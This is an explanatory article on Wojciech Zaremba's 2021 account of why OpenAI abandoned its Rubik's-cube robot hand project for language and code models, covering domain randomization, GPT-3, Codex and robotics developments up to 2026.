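# Wojciech Zaremba on why OpenAI gave up robotics: the 2021 Lex Fridman interview

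## The interview and the robot hand that OpenAI built

Wojciech Zaremba is one of the founders of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later made ChatGPT. For several years he ran its robotics team, which trained a human-like robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. OpenAI then gave up robotics, and Zaremba moved to the teams that build language models. On 29 August 2021, the computer scientist Lex Fridman released an interview with him that runs to almost three hours. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Wojciech Zaremba* (2021), episode 215 of the podcast, Zaremba explained, among other things, what the hand had achieved and what had made the work so hard.

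Much of the conversation is about aliens, psychedelics, sleep, love and death. Language models come up after 18 minutes and again after an hour and a quarter, followed by AI safety and Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code. The discussion of robots and self-driving cars lasts about twenty minutes, from 1:45 to 2:05. Speech-recognition software produced the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript and left out the speakers' names, so anyone quoting from it has to be careful. For instance, it was Fridman who was enthusiastic about robots in the home, while Zaremba had doubts.

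In July 2021 Zaremba talked to Lukas Biewald on *Gradient Dissent*, the podcast of Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking machine-learning experiments. In the episode, *What could make AI conscious?*, he disclosed that he had disbanded the robotics team. He also described how he came to OpenAI. Greg Brockman, another founder, first told him about the idea in New York, at a 5 p.m. meeting that Zaremba overslept for because he did his research at night and went to bed at six or seven in the morning. In November 2015 the future founders met in Napa. Sam Altman asked everyone at the table why nobody had yet seen aliens, and the care they took over their answers persuaded Zaremba that he wanted to work with them. He became head of robotics. By the time he spoke to Fridman, he was managing the language team, whose best-known model was GPT-3, and the Codex team, whose work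 was behind GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers.

### Four terms

Both interviews assume some vocabulary. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. A program rewards the model for good outcomes without showing it the right action, and over many attempts the model learns to favour whatever earned the reward. *Supervised learning* trains the model to reproduce recorded examples of the right answer or action, such as a picture of a block paired with the block's true position, or a recording of a person steering a robot arm.

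*Pretraining* is a general stage of training that comes before training for a particular job, and the robot hand did not have it. Zaremba's example of pretraining was GPT-3. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word over a vast amount of text, and the model developed internal representations that let it attempt many tasks straight away.

A *simulation* is a program that calculates how objects move and collide. A simulated robot never wears out and does no damage when it drops things, and thousands of copies can practise at once. But a model trained this way learns the simulator's physics, including its mistakes.

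### Why a hand, and why a cube

The experiments date from 2018 and 2019. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, places them at the start of work on turning objects within a robot hand, followed by several better systems. They still matter here because they were the results Zaremba had when he changed his mind.

Zaremba started from successes in games. AlphaGo, from the rival laboratory DeepMind, had shown that reinforcement learning could produce a superhuman Go player, and OpenAI was applying the same method to Dota 2, a team video game. He wondered whether it could also train machines to do arbitrary tasks in the physical world. The robots he saw around him were each fitted to one job. A robot that opened bottles would most likely have a bottle opener at the end of its arm, which he regarded as a hack. A human hand is more like five small arms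 side by side, and it can handle a huge range of objects. So the team took a human-like hand and looked for a task that would count as real progress. Zaremba told Fridman that they chose solving a Rubik's cube with one hand because they thought the finger movements could not be programmed in advance, and that they had picked the hand for the same reason.

The hand was the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which a British firm had sold since 2005. It has five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). Few people used it because it was so hard to control.

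Simulation is cheaper, but Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, said in Axios' *A robot hand is a breakthrough for more capable AI* (2018) that it is hard to know what progress in a simulator amounts to, whereas a real robot is "a no-bullshit reality thing". Zaremba similarly complained to Biewald that researchers had been able to make simulated humanoids walk for years without any of it working on a real machine. The project's timeline supports them both. According to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand* (2019), a post for the general public, the team began in May 2017 and had a simulated hand solving the cube by July, but the real hand took until October 2019.

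### Dactyl and the block

On the way there the team built Dactyl, a system that turned a plain block in the palm until a chosen face pointed the right way. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*. The hand sat in a cage with 16 cameras to track its fingertips and three ordinary cameras that could watch the block. One neural network estimated the block's position and orientation from the pictures. The team trained it by supervised learning on images from the simulator, where the right answer is always available. A second network, the policy, used those estimates and the fingertip positions to set how far to move each joint, about twelve times a second.

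The policy learned by reinforcement. If *d*(*t*) is the angle still separating the block from its target at moment *t*, the reward at each step was

*r*(*t*) = *d*(*t*) − *d*(*t* + 1),

so that turning the block closer to the target earned points and turning it away lost them. Reaching the target earned 5 more, and dropping the block cost 20. Once the block was in place, the program set a new target, and so on until the hand dropped it, ran out of time or had done fifty in a row.

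All this training took place in simulation, and the simulation was wrong in known ways. For example, it turned the joints directly, whereas the real hand pulls on tendons, and it treated soft contacts as rigid. To compensate, the team used *domain randomization*, which meant training the policy in a great many simulations with different physics. Each attempt varied the friction (between 0.7 and 1.3 times the standard value), the masses (between 0.5 and 1.5 times), gravity and, slightly, the size of the block. The program also added noise and delays and gave the block small random shoves. For the vision network, it changed the lighting, colours and camera positions. A policy that works across all these variations has a fair chance of working on the real hand, because real conditions can resemble one more variation.

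Randomizing the simulation made learning much slower. The policy needed about three years of simulated experience in a single fixed simulation and about a hundred years with everything randomized, which raised the training time on OpenAI's computers from an hour and a half to fifty hours. But randomization also made the policies work better on the real hand. Over ten trials, policies trained with full randomization managed a median of 13 rotations in a row, compared with zero for those trained without any.

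Those ten trials ranged from one rotation to the maximum of fifty. In simulation the median was fifty, so the gap between simulation and reality had narrowed but not closed. The hand failed almost entirely with a sphere. Sometimes an edge of the object got caught in a screw hole that the simulator didn't include. Andrychowicz and colleagues said broken hardware was one of their main difficulties, because every repair changed the robot a little. Even so, the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told MIT Technology Review, "I was kind of amazed," for its article *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube*.

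### From the block to the cube

A Rubik's cube is much harder to manipulate than a block. It has 26 outer pieces, its faces jam if they are slightly out of line, and the hand has to turn one face while holding the rest. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team, led by Zaremba, approached the problem. They used existing software, Kociemba's algorithm, to work out the sequence of moves. The policy had to carry these out with two kinds of action: a *flip*, which brings a different face to the top, and a *rotation*, a quarter turn of the top face.

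The main novelty was *automatic domain randomization*, in which the training program sets the randomization ranges. For Dactyl, people had set them by hand, which was slow, and the settings became outdated. When the team put their 2018 policy back on the hand a year later, its median fell from 13 rotations to 2, presumably because they had since altered the hardware.

The range for gravity, for example, starts as a single value, the ordinary one. From time to time the program fixes gravity at one edge of its current range, draws all the other properties at random from theirs, and counts how many moves the policy completes. After enough of these tests, it averages the counts. If the average is above an upper threshold, the program moves that edge outwards by a fixed step, and if it is below a lower threshold, the program moves the edge back in. It does the same for every other property, so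 training gets harder as the policy improves. By the end, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is 9.8), the simulated cube measured anything from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, and the heaviest cube weighed more than four times as much as the lightest.

To compare policies, Akkaya and colleagues boiled the breadth of training down to one number, which they called entropy. For *d* properties, each with a range from a low value *L* to a high value *H*, it is the average logarithm of the widths:

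entropy = (1/*d*) × Σ log(*H* − *L*).

On the old block task, this number closely tracked success on the real hand. Two weeks of training with manually set ranges gave a median of one rotation, two weeks with automatically set ranges gave 11.5, and the broadest and longest training gave 42.

No single way of moving suits both a light, slippery cube and a heavy, stiff one, so the policy used memory to adapt to the cube in the hand. It was a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next, and could therefore infer that particular cube's properties. Zaremba told Fridman that, similarly, someone who picks up a glass right after bench-pressing lifts it much too fast and needs a second to adjust. The policy could detect that one side of the cube was stiff and press harder next time.

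There is decent evidence for this beyond the analogy. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip took longest, and the time then settled at about four seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than at the start. When the team wiped the memory in mid-trial, the policy slowed down and then recovered. When they disabled a joint, it failed more often at first and then partly adapted. They also trained a small separate network to predict the cube's properties from the memory. Within seconds, it could predict whether the cube was larger or smaller than average with more than 80% accuracy. Its predictions for mass were little better than chance, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly.

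### How well it worked

Training for the cube took months and amounted to roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, using 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines. To test the hand, the team had it scramble a solved cube, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one and easier to set up correctly. They generated one random scramble with the software used in official competitions and used it in every trial. It took 43 moves, made up of 26 rotations and 17 flips. "Half" in the table means the first 22 moves.

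| Training | How the system knew the angles of the faces | Entropy | Average moves completed | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | −0.569 | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | −0.084 | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 0.467 | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
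| Automatic ranges, months (best policy) | Sensors in the cube | 0.479 | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The same best policy | Cameras only | 0.479 | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

These are the source of the 60% and 20% that most reports quoted. Two successes in ten trials would fit a true success rate of anywhere from about 3% to about 56%, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the improvement from the first row to the fourth is too large to be luck. The team also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, threw a blanket over it and prodded the cube with a plush giraffe. They did not score these tests, but the hand kept turning faces in all of them, even though none of these conditions had come up in training.

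A delay in sending commands to the hand could make as much difference as the training method. Zaremba told Fridman that one colleague's policy performed far better at the cube than anyone else's, and for a while nobody knew why. The policy was the same as the others, but the colleague was running it from a laptop with a faster processor, so its commands reached the hand with less delay. That explanation is plausible because the policy issues a new command every 80 milliseconds. Zaremba concluded that bugs on a real robot can be very hard to see, and that a robot cannot wait. He wanted to build enormous models with time to think, whose answers would be worth waiting five minutes for, but a robot hand has to react before the cube slips out.

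### The argument of October 2019

OpenAI's announcement started a row within days. The loudest critic was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic about neural networks, who called the work impressive but its presentation misleading. He objected that an ordinary algorithm from 1992 had chosen the moves, so the network had not learned to solve the puzzle. He also objected that the cube contained Bluetooth sensors and that even at its best the hand completed only one full scramble in five. He repeated these criticisms later that year in The Gradient's *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*. The Washington Post had to correct a story that got the algorithm's role wrong.

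Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he was "surprised and saddened by all the bad faith criticism", according to The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed has the AI community at war*. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University found the research interesting but objected to "weapons-grade press releases". Zaremba answered Marcus point by point, and *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) reproduces part of the exchange. Zaremba conceded that results without the sensors were weaker and blamed the vision system, which he thought could improve. When Marcus then said that the success rate on a full scramble without sensors was zero, Zaremba replied, "Not true Gary." His team's paper reports 0 successes in 10 trials, so Marcus was right about the published trials, though Zaremba may have had other attempts in mind.

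The complaint about the algorithm is the weakest of the three. OpenAI named Kociemba's algorithm in its post, and finding the moves didn't require a neural network. The robot-learning researcher Alex Irpan (2019) thought using the algorithm hardly mattered for robotics, although he faulted OpenAI's video for not mentioning it. The sensors bothered him more, because he couldn't find any statement in the post that the 60% success rate depended on them. The post was also loose about difficulty, calling the full scramble "maximally difficult" when the paper's term is "fair", meaning drawn at random. This makes the 60% sound like the rate for an ordinary scrambled cube, when it is the rate for half a scramble. Even Irpan, who had read the paper closely, took it for the rate on average scrambles.

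His deeper doubt was about how much the randomization had contributed. Randomization was supposed to spare engineers from building accurate simulators, yet the team had built a rather accurate one. For Dactyl they had fitted 264 values to the real hand. For the cube they added simulated tendons and pulleys, and by Irpan's reading of their results this change alone raised the number of face rotations from 4.8 to 14.3. Liang and Kurenkov, in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, made a related point that each new task would need its own rewards, simulation and laboratory set-up, and this one had taken 18 authors. That is a serious objection to a project meant to achieve generality, because even with a general-purpose hand, each skill took months of work specific to that skill.

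In October 2019, Irpan found two outcomes plausible. Robot learning might come down to rich simulators and enormous amounts of computing power, or randomization might only ever be a preliminary step before training on data from real robots, however much computing power was available.

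## Zaremba's case: robots lacked data, while text and code had plenty

In October 2020, a year after showing the cube, OpenAI decided to stop its robotics research, before it was clear which of Irpan's two outcomes would come true. Zaremba first made the decision public in the 3 June 2021 episode of Gradient Dissent, when Biewald asked why he had chosen to work on robotics. Press coverage came more than a month later. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) reported the closing on 20 July and credited VentureBeat with the story, so it is easy to misdate the disclosure to July. The October date comes from an OpenAI spokesperson's statement to VentureBeat. Fridman's interview followed about twelve weeks after Biewald's.

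Zaremba gave most of his reasons to Biewald. He talked more about the practical obstacles with Fridman, and that was the only interview in which he put a price on what he would do instead.

### Why robots looked like a poor bet

Zaremba judged the robotics project by how much it helped OpenAI reach its goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across the range of mental work. He told Biewald that OpenAI's methods worked extremely well wherever there was plenty of data, but that there wasn't plenty of data for robots.

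Robots lacked varied data, even though Zaremba told Fridman that a simulator can supply an infinite amount of data. The hand had practised for 13,000 simulated years, but only at turning one kind of cube with one kind of hand. When the team started, they expected to go very far with reinforcement learning on data the system generated itself. By 2021 Zaremba thought that pretraining gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points", and that other techniques could follow. He cited no measurement, so the hundredfold is a figure of speech. His point was that a language model gets a broad grounding from text people have already written, while nobody had a comparable record of robots doing many different things.

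Zaremba told Fridman that he wanted first-person experience recorded by robots as they solved various problems, and that with gigabytes of it, progress would be very easy. "Gigabytes" can't be literally right, because a few hours of video fill several gigabytes. He presumably meant something closer to the quantity and variety of text on the internet.

Zaremba also gave the best version of the data argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast, although he was talking about AI therapists. He said neural networks need something like a thousand times more data than people do, but some domains contain a million times more data than a person learns from, so a network can still outperform people there. Applied to robots, the argument is discouraging, because networks still need the extra data and robotics doesn't have it. He also described computing power, algorithms and data as three levers whose effects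 multiply. If that is right, buying more computers does little for a field that has almost no data.

Robots were also harder to work with than software. They need maintenance, nobody can copy one a million times, and it is hard to replay a situation exactly. They also have to act in real time, as the episode with the faster laptop had shown. Akkaya and colleagues reduced the maintenance problem by working with the hand's manufacturer to make it more reliable, and better tensioners alone made the finger tendons last roughly five to ten times longer. But a more reliable hand still couldn't be copied like a program. Zaremba expected AI to advance first in the digital world, where a company can send a new program to billions of people very quickly, whereas it has to manufacture and deliver robots.

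He told Biewald that he preferred fields with only one or two unsolved problems, and robotics had several at once. As a hypothetical illustration, if each problem independently had a 50% chance of being solved, and all of them had to be solved, a field with one problem would succeed half the time and a field with four about 6% of the time.

*Bye Bye Bots*, a short comment on the closing, argues instead that the algorithms needed too much data, since an infant learns from only one body's worth. Zaremba would have agreed with part of this, since he told Fridman he believed later algorithms would need vastly less data, but he was betting on what would work sooner. A reader who signed as Oliver Brock raised an objection that is harder to answer in a comment under Oitzman's article, linking to videos of a robot hand doing similar manipulation with no learning and no data. If so, data was not the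 bottleneck for handling a cube, though it might still be for a robot that has to handle everything.

### What a robotics company should have done

Zaremba told Biewald that he still believed quite strongly in the team's approach, that the decision had been hard, and that he thought a company devoted to robotics would have carried on. He then described two ways to get past the shortage of data.

One option was to pay for the data. Zaremba would look for a task with a big enough market and fairly simple movements, and hire many people to guide robots through it by *teleoperation*, or remote control. ("Teleoperation" is Fridman's word. The transcript of the Biewald interview has "parallel operation", probably a mishearing.) Each attempt would produce a *trajectory*, a record of what the robot sensed and did at every moment. He suggested a million trajectories to Biewald and a budget of about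 $10 million to Fridman, which comes to about $10 per trajectory if both figures describe the same plan. The company would then train a model on the recordings by supervised learning. Once the robots were working, people would correct their mistakes and feed the corrections back into training. Fridman said Tesla works on self-driving cars this way, and Zaremba called it the way to go.

This was a big change for Zaremba, who had spent years on reinforcement learning. He still thought it was very powerful, but he told Biewald that people were so excited about it that they almost avoided supervised learning, which kept surprising him with how much it could do.

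The other way was to wait for powerful video models. A model as capable with video as GPT-3 was with text would have a lot of common sense about the physical world, and should be much easier to train to handle objects. But a word carries a lot of information in a few bits, while even a 300-by-300 image has 90,000 pixels, and a video model must process several images at a time. Zaremba thought video would take orders of magnitude more computing power than text, and he told Fridman it was unclear whether enough existed. A model that large would also struggle to run in real time, which was one of the obstacles he was trying to avoid.

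### Other explanations

OpenAI's spokesperson gave VentureBeat a somewhat different reason, which did not mention a shortage of data. The company had refocused the team because other approaches, "such as reinforcement learning with human feedback", led to faster progress in its reinforcement learning research. In that method, people judge a model's outputs, and training rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer. Zaremba gave Biewald the example of telling a model whether its summary of a text was good. The two reasons are compatible, because people can judge large numbers of summaries without having to repair a robot.

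VentureBeat suggested that OpenAI might have made the decision for financial reasons. Robotics is expensive, and other companies had struggled with it or given it up. Rethink Robotics had closed after failing to find a buyer, Honda had retired its Asimo robot, and Boston Dynamics had passed from Google to SoftBank and then to Hyundai. OpenAI, meanwhile, had a $1 billion investment from Microsoft and could sell access to GPT-3. Microsoft announced an exclusive licence for the model towards the end of 2020, around the time of the decision, and by the following year more than 300 apps were using it. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, another of the cube paper's authors, describes teaching a robot to play checkers in 2016 as "very fun and super cool, and really far away from any form of commercialization".

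All this is circumstantial, and Zaremba's own figure counts against the simplest explanation, that OpenAI couldn't afford the data. Ten million dollars of recordings would have come to 1% of Microsoft's investment. The figure also weakens the claim that OpenAI gave up robotics only for lack of data, since it could have bought some of what was missing. But $10 million would have bought only enough recordings for one saleable product, not the robot equivalent of the internet, and a product for one job did little for AGI. Most likely, OpenAI wanted to focus its limited staff and attention on text, which looked more promising. Zaremba more or less said so when he told Biewald that the company had started all sorts of projects in its early days, before it knew what it wanted to build, and had narrowed them down as this became clearer.

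Sam Altman gave a compatible account on Bill Gates's podcast in January 2024. "We started robots too early," he said, according to MSPoweruser's *We're advancing way too fast with AI*, and the work had been "hard for the wrong reasons". He also said that OpenAI had always planned to return to robotics. Zaremba had not mentioned such a plan when he explained the closing to Biewald, and OpenAI was taking an interest in robots again when Altman spoke.

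Zaremba's testimony is good evidence that the lack of data mattered a lot to him. He ran the team and closed it, so he is about the best witness to his own thinking, and his praise for the approach he gave up makes him more credible. But he was speaking at least eight months after the decision, when he already knew how well the models for code had turned out. By August he was managing the teams behind those models and using Fridman's podcast to recruit for them. His testimony also can't establish how much the lack of data mattered to the rest of OpenAI's leadership, or what another two years of work on the hand would have produced.

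### GPT-3

GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next word, and Zaremba explained to Fridman that this is useful because people can rephrase many tasks as texts to complete. The natural continuation of a question is its answer. If someone writes "EN" and an English sentence, followed by "FR", the most likely continuation is the sentence in French. If someone writes the opening of an interview with Elon Musk, GPT-3 will produce a plausible imitation of Musk talking about Mars.

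*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3 in May 2020, five months before OpenAI gave up on robots. The model had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, which was ten times as many as any earlier language model of the same general type. Researchers usually adapted a language model to a new task by training it further on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues instead left the model unchanged and put an instruction, often with between 10 and 100 worked examples, into the text it was to continue. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with more. The last figure matched or beat the best models that had been trained specially for such questions and, like GPT-3, could not look anything up. GPT-3 did poorly elsewhere, including on some tests of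 reading comprehension. Still, it could attempt a new task from a paragraph of text, whereas each new skill on the robot hand had taken months of work.

Zaremba acknowledged GPT-3's main weakness, which was that it could write a few coherent paragraphs but lost coherence in longer pieces. He thought this was because it had learned from texts by people and had never trained on its own mistakes. If he told the imitation Musk that Musk was his wife, the model would carry on as if this were true, whereas the real Musk would object. Each error becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next word, so it leads to more errors. The robot hand, by contrast, learned entirely from its own attempts. Learning this way may be part of what Zaremba meant when he said other techniques could follow pretraining.

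### Codex and Copilot

GPT-3 could write simple programs, such as a function that adds two numbers, although nobody had trained it specifically to program. Zaremba told Fridman that OpenAI therefore decided to build a model that was good at programming, which its own staff did every day. That model was Codex, and GitHub built the first product on it, Copilot. A programmer writes a comment describing what should happen next, and Copilot suggests code, sometimes as much as ten lines. When Zaremba once asked it to smooth some data, it used a standard library function he hadn't known existed. Unlike a web search, it took account of the libraries and variables already in his program. He hoped that Codex would also let people control calendars and word processors by talking to them, and let biologists program without spending years learning how.

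In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues describe collecting 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories in May 2020. They removed files that were probably machine-generated, which left 159 gigabytes. Robotics had no comparable supply of readily available data.

To test Codex, OpenAI researchers wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems. They wrote the problems by hand because the training data came from GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published ones. Each problem describes a function in words and comes with about eight *unit tests*, short checks that run the finished function and compare its output with the right answer. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-3 solved none. With a hundred attempts at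 each problem, Codex produced at least one working program for 70.2% of them.

Results like these depend on how one counts, and Chen and colleagues used a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. For each problem they had the model write *n* programs, of which *c* passed the tests, and calculated

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the probability that *k* programs, picked at random from the *n*, are all wrong. Suppose the model writes ten programs and three of them work. For one attempt, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, as one would expect. For five attempts, there are 252 ways to pick five programs from the ten and 21 ways to pick five from the seven bad ones, so the answer is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The tempting shortcut, 1 − 0.7⁵, gives only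 0.83, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. They wrote 200 programs for each problem and averaged the results over all 164.

Making a hundred attempts at a program helps only if you can tell which one works. Zaremba told Fridman he was excited that a computer can run a model's code and see what happens, whereas a person has to judge whether its prose makes sense. He imagined models that wrote their own tests and kept improving in a loop. The Codex experiments show roughly how much such tests help. A version with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. When it made a hundred attempts and submitted the one it rated most probable, it solved 44.5%. Using the unit tests to choose among the hundred attempts raised the figure to 77.5%. Passing a test proves only that the program does what the test checks, and Zaremba agreed with Fridman that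 nuclear power stations were not the place to start.

The Codex of 2021 was much less capable than the coding agents of late 2026, which write, run and correct whole programs. It had trained on hundreds of millions of lines of code, far more than any programmer sees in a career, yet Chen and colleagues expected a strong student to solve more of the problems than Codex after one introductory course. When they strung simple instructions together, such as converting text to lower case and then removing every third character, each additional instruction cut the success rate by a factor of two or three.

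"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", the Codex paper, reports a result that complicates Zaremba's case for pretraining. The researchers had expected Codex to do better if it started from a GPT model that already knew language than if it started from scratch. It learned faster but ended up no better, possibly because there was so much code to learn from. For Codex, the abundance of code seems to have mattered more than any general intelligence carried over from text. That supports his claim that progress comes where data is plentiful, but lends less support to the idea that pretraining on one kind of data makes everything after it easy to learn.

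### Who moved

The two papers' author lists give some idea of where the robotics team went. Eight of the cube paper's 18 authors are also among the Codex paper's 58: Bob McGrew, Alex Paino, Matthias Plappert, Nikolas Tezak, Jerry Tworek, Peter Welinder, Qiming Yuan and Zaremba. Tworek and Yuan are among the five equal contributors the Codex paper lists first. Another of the 18, Mateusz Litwin, is on the GPT-3 paper.

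An author list doesn't show when or why someone changed teams, and the other nine may have gone anywhere. But the GPT-3 paper appeared in May 2020, so at least one of the cube's authors was working on language before OpenAI decided to give up robotics. OpenAI also collected the code for Codex that month. The move from robots to text and code had probably begun by October 2020.

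## Was Zaremba right about robots? The disputes and the evidence since 2021

### Data or touch

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has quantified the data shortage that made Zaremba give up on robotics. In *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics* (2025), he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model.

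Teleoperation can't close a gap like that, because an hour of work yields at most an hour of data. By January 2026 OpenAI had about 100 people recording robot movements in San Francisco. If each recorded for six hours a day, five days a week, they would produce about 156,000 hours of data a year, or 18 years of continuous experience. At that rate, they would need more than 5,000 years to record 100,000 years of data. This estimate assumes that an hour of reading is equal to an hour of steering a robot arm, which nobody has shown. Goldberg wants companies to build useful robots with conventional engineering first and let them collect data on the job, as Waymo's driverless cars do.

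Rodney Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. Brooks cofounded iRobot and Rethink Robotics, whose failure VentureBeat had mentioned when OpenAI closed its first robotics team. In his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he objects that humanoid makers train on video and recorded movements, which leave out what a hand feels. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks describes a demonstration by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to light a match, despite being able to see it. Engineers spent decades learning to capture sound and pictures before neural networks made good use of them, and nobody has done the same for touch. If Brooks is right, Zaremba's $10 million of recordings would have come too early, because the robots had no good way to record touch.

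OpenAI's robot hand is a partial counterexample, since it could turn the faces of a cube even though its policy had no sense of touch. More recent results also favour data. In November 2026 Nvidia released GR00T 2, a model for controlling robots, and tested it on 50 tasks for which it had no training on the robot in question. It succeeded 40% of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix. Nvidia's researchers then added five demonstrations per task, less than three minutes of recording, and trained the model for another half an hour on a single graphics card, which raised the success rate to 95%. This is close to what Zaremba hoped pretraining would do for robots.

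The datasets behind such models are still small by Goldberg's standard. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree trained its UnifoLM-WLA-1.0 on about 2,500 hours of recordings from real robots, or three and a half months round the clock. But a narrow job may not need much more. Google DeepMind reported that the humanoid robot Apollo 2 sorted metal brackets in Mercedes factories with 96% success, although the company has published no failure rates for long-term operation.

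Brooks's case is stronger for work that needs precise contact. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, says robots still tend to get stuck on the last few millimetres when fitting parts together. Nvidia reached success rates of 94% for plugging in a cable and 96% for a charger, but only after using reinforcement learning on real robots for those particular tasks.

One way to tell whether hardware or training is the obstacle is to have a skilled person do the task by remote control, using only what the robot's cameras and sensors supply. If the person succeeds where the policy fails, the hardware is good enough and the problem is the training. The staff of OpenAI's lab fold laundry with ordinary robot arms, so by roughly this test, hardware is not what keeps robots from folding it themselves. Whether hardware is the obstacle in fine assembly is still unknown.

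### Can simulation replace real data?

Goldberg accepts that simulation works well for walking and acrobatics, but doubts that it will work as well for handling objects. The case for simulation has become stronger since OpenAI's robot hand, partly because simulators are now useful for more than training policies.

Nvidia's ASPIRE, for instance, uses a simulated robot to debug code. An AI agent writes a control program, runs it, and logs what the robot recognized, where it tried to grip, which path it took and what it hit. When an attempt fails, the agent searches the log for the step that went wrong, edits the program and tries again. It saves what works to a library for later tasks. According to 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026), Nvidia switched the agent to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the day that model came out. By the next morning, ASPIRE was succeeding in 99% of attempts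 on LIBERO-Pro, a set of 80 simulated tasks.

No one had to steer a robot through those tasks. But while OpenAI's hand had started with no prior training, this agent started with what Astra had learned from human text, pictures and code, so simulation hardly replaced human examples.

High scores in a simulator are also weak evidence of how well a robot will work in the real world. The same model scored only 19.6% on a set of 16 real tasks. The tasks and the surrounding software were different, so the two figures don't measure the gap between simulation and reality, but the lower one is a good reason not to quote the 99% simulator score alone. Nvidia, which makes simulation software, still used real robots to learn how to plug in a cable.

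A fair test would run one policy on the same tasks in both settings, then add real recordings a few minutes at a time to see how much is needed to close the gap. GR00T 2's five demonstrations suggest that the amount could be small. For now, simulation seems able to replace much of the practice a robot needs, but not the last stage. This is closer to the second outcome Irpan foresaw in 2019, in which robots train first in simulation and then finish on real data.

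### OpenAI's second attempt

OpenAI returned to robots through other companies. It led an investment in the Norwegian firm 1X in March 2023. In February 2024 it invested in the American humanoid maker Figure and agreed to develop AI models for Figure's robots. Peter Welinder, who co-wrote the cube paper and was by then a vice president at OpenAI, said the partnership would "open up new possibilities for how robots can help in everyday life" (Fortune, 2024). That May, OpenAI was advertising for a robotics researcher to train models for "our partners' robots", according to *OpenAI is restarting its robotics research group* (Oitzman, 2024).

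Figure ended the partnership in February 2025 because it wanted to develop its own AI together with its hardware. OpenAI began building a lab in San Francisco the same month, which Business Insider revealed in January 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's summary of that report, about 100 people worked there in three shifts, using 3D-printed controllers to steer robot arms while cameras recorded the scene. They started with tasks such as putting a rubber duck in a cup, and moved on to loading a toaster and folding clothes. The lab had more than quadrupled in size within a year, and OpenAI was planning a second one in Richmond, California. But people familiar with the work described it as exploratory and not central to the company's mission, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026).

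This was the first of the two routes that Zaremba had described to Biewald, but he had suggested picking a single task with a large market. OpenAI instead wanted "general-purpose robotics", the phrase used in *Operations Program Manager*, its advertisement for someone to help run the data collection.

Zaremba's other route was to wait for powerful video models. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's researchers thought the best way forward was to build on Sora, the company's video generator, because a model has to capture something of how the physical world works to produce realistic video. 宋 (2026), in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*, adds that they meant to transfer what the video model had learned into a policy for robots. Five years after Zaremba explained why he had closed the first robotics team, the second was following both parts of his advice.

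OpenAI broke up the team before either plan was complete. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reported on 13 November that the researchers had joined the main research group under Mark Chen, while the applied robotics and hardware staff had moved to a division under Greg Brockman. OpenAI had booked a stand at a robotics conference in Austin that week, and Shao found it empty. The company said it made the change because its general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, had turned out to be able to control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took this to mean that OpenAI considers robotics "no longer a special problem".

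OpenAI disputes that it has given up on robots. A spokesperson told Shao that the change was meant to speed the work up. David Schnurr, an engineer at the company, responded to the news on X that robotics research was continuing and had 15 open positions, though 钟 (2026), in *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队*, points out that the company was advertising more than 800 jobs in all. OpenAI also says it is still developing a humanoid, which Sam Altman wants to first show publicly in 2027. This differs from 2020, when OpenAI stopped the research itself.

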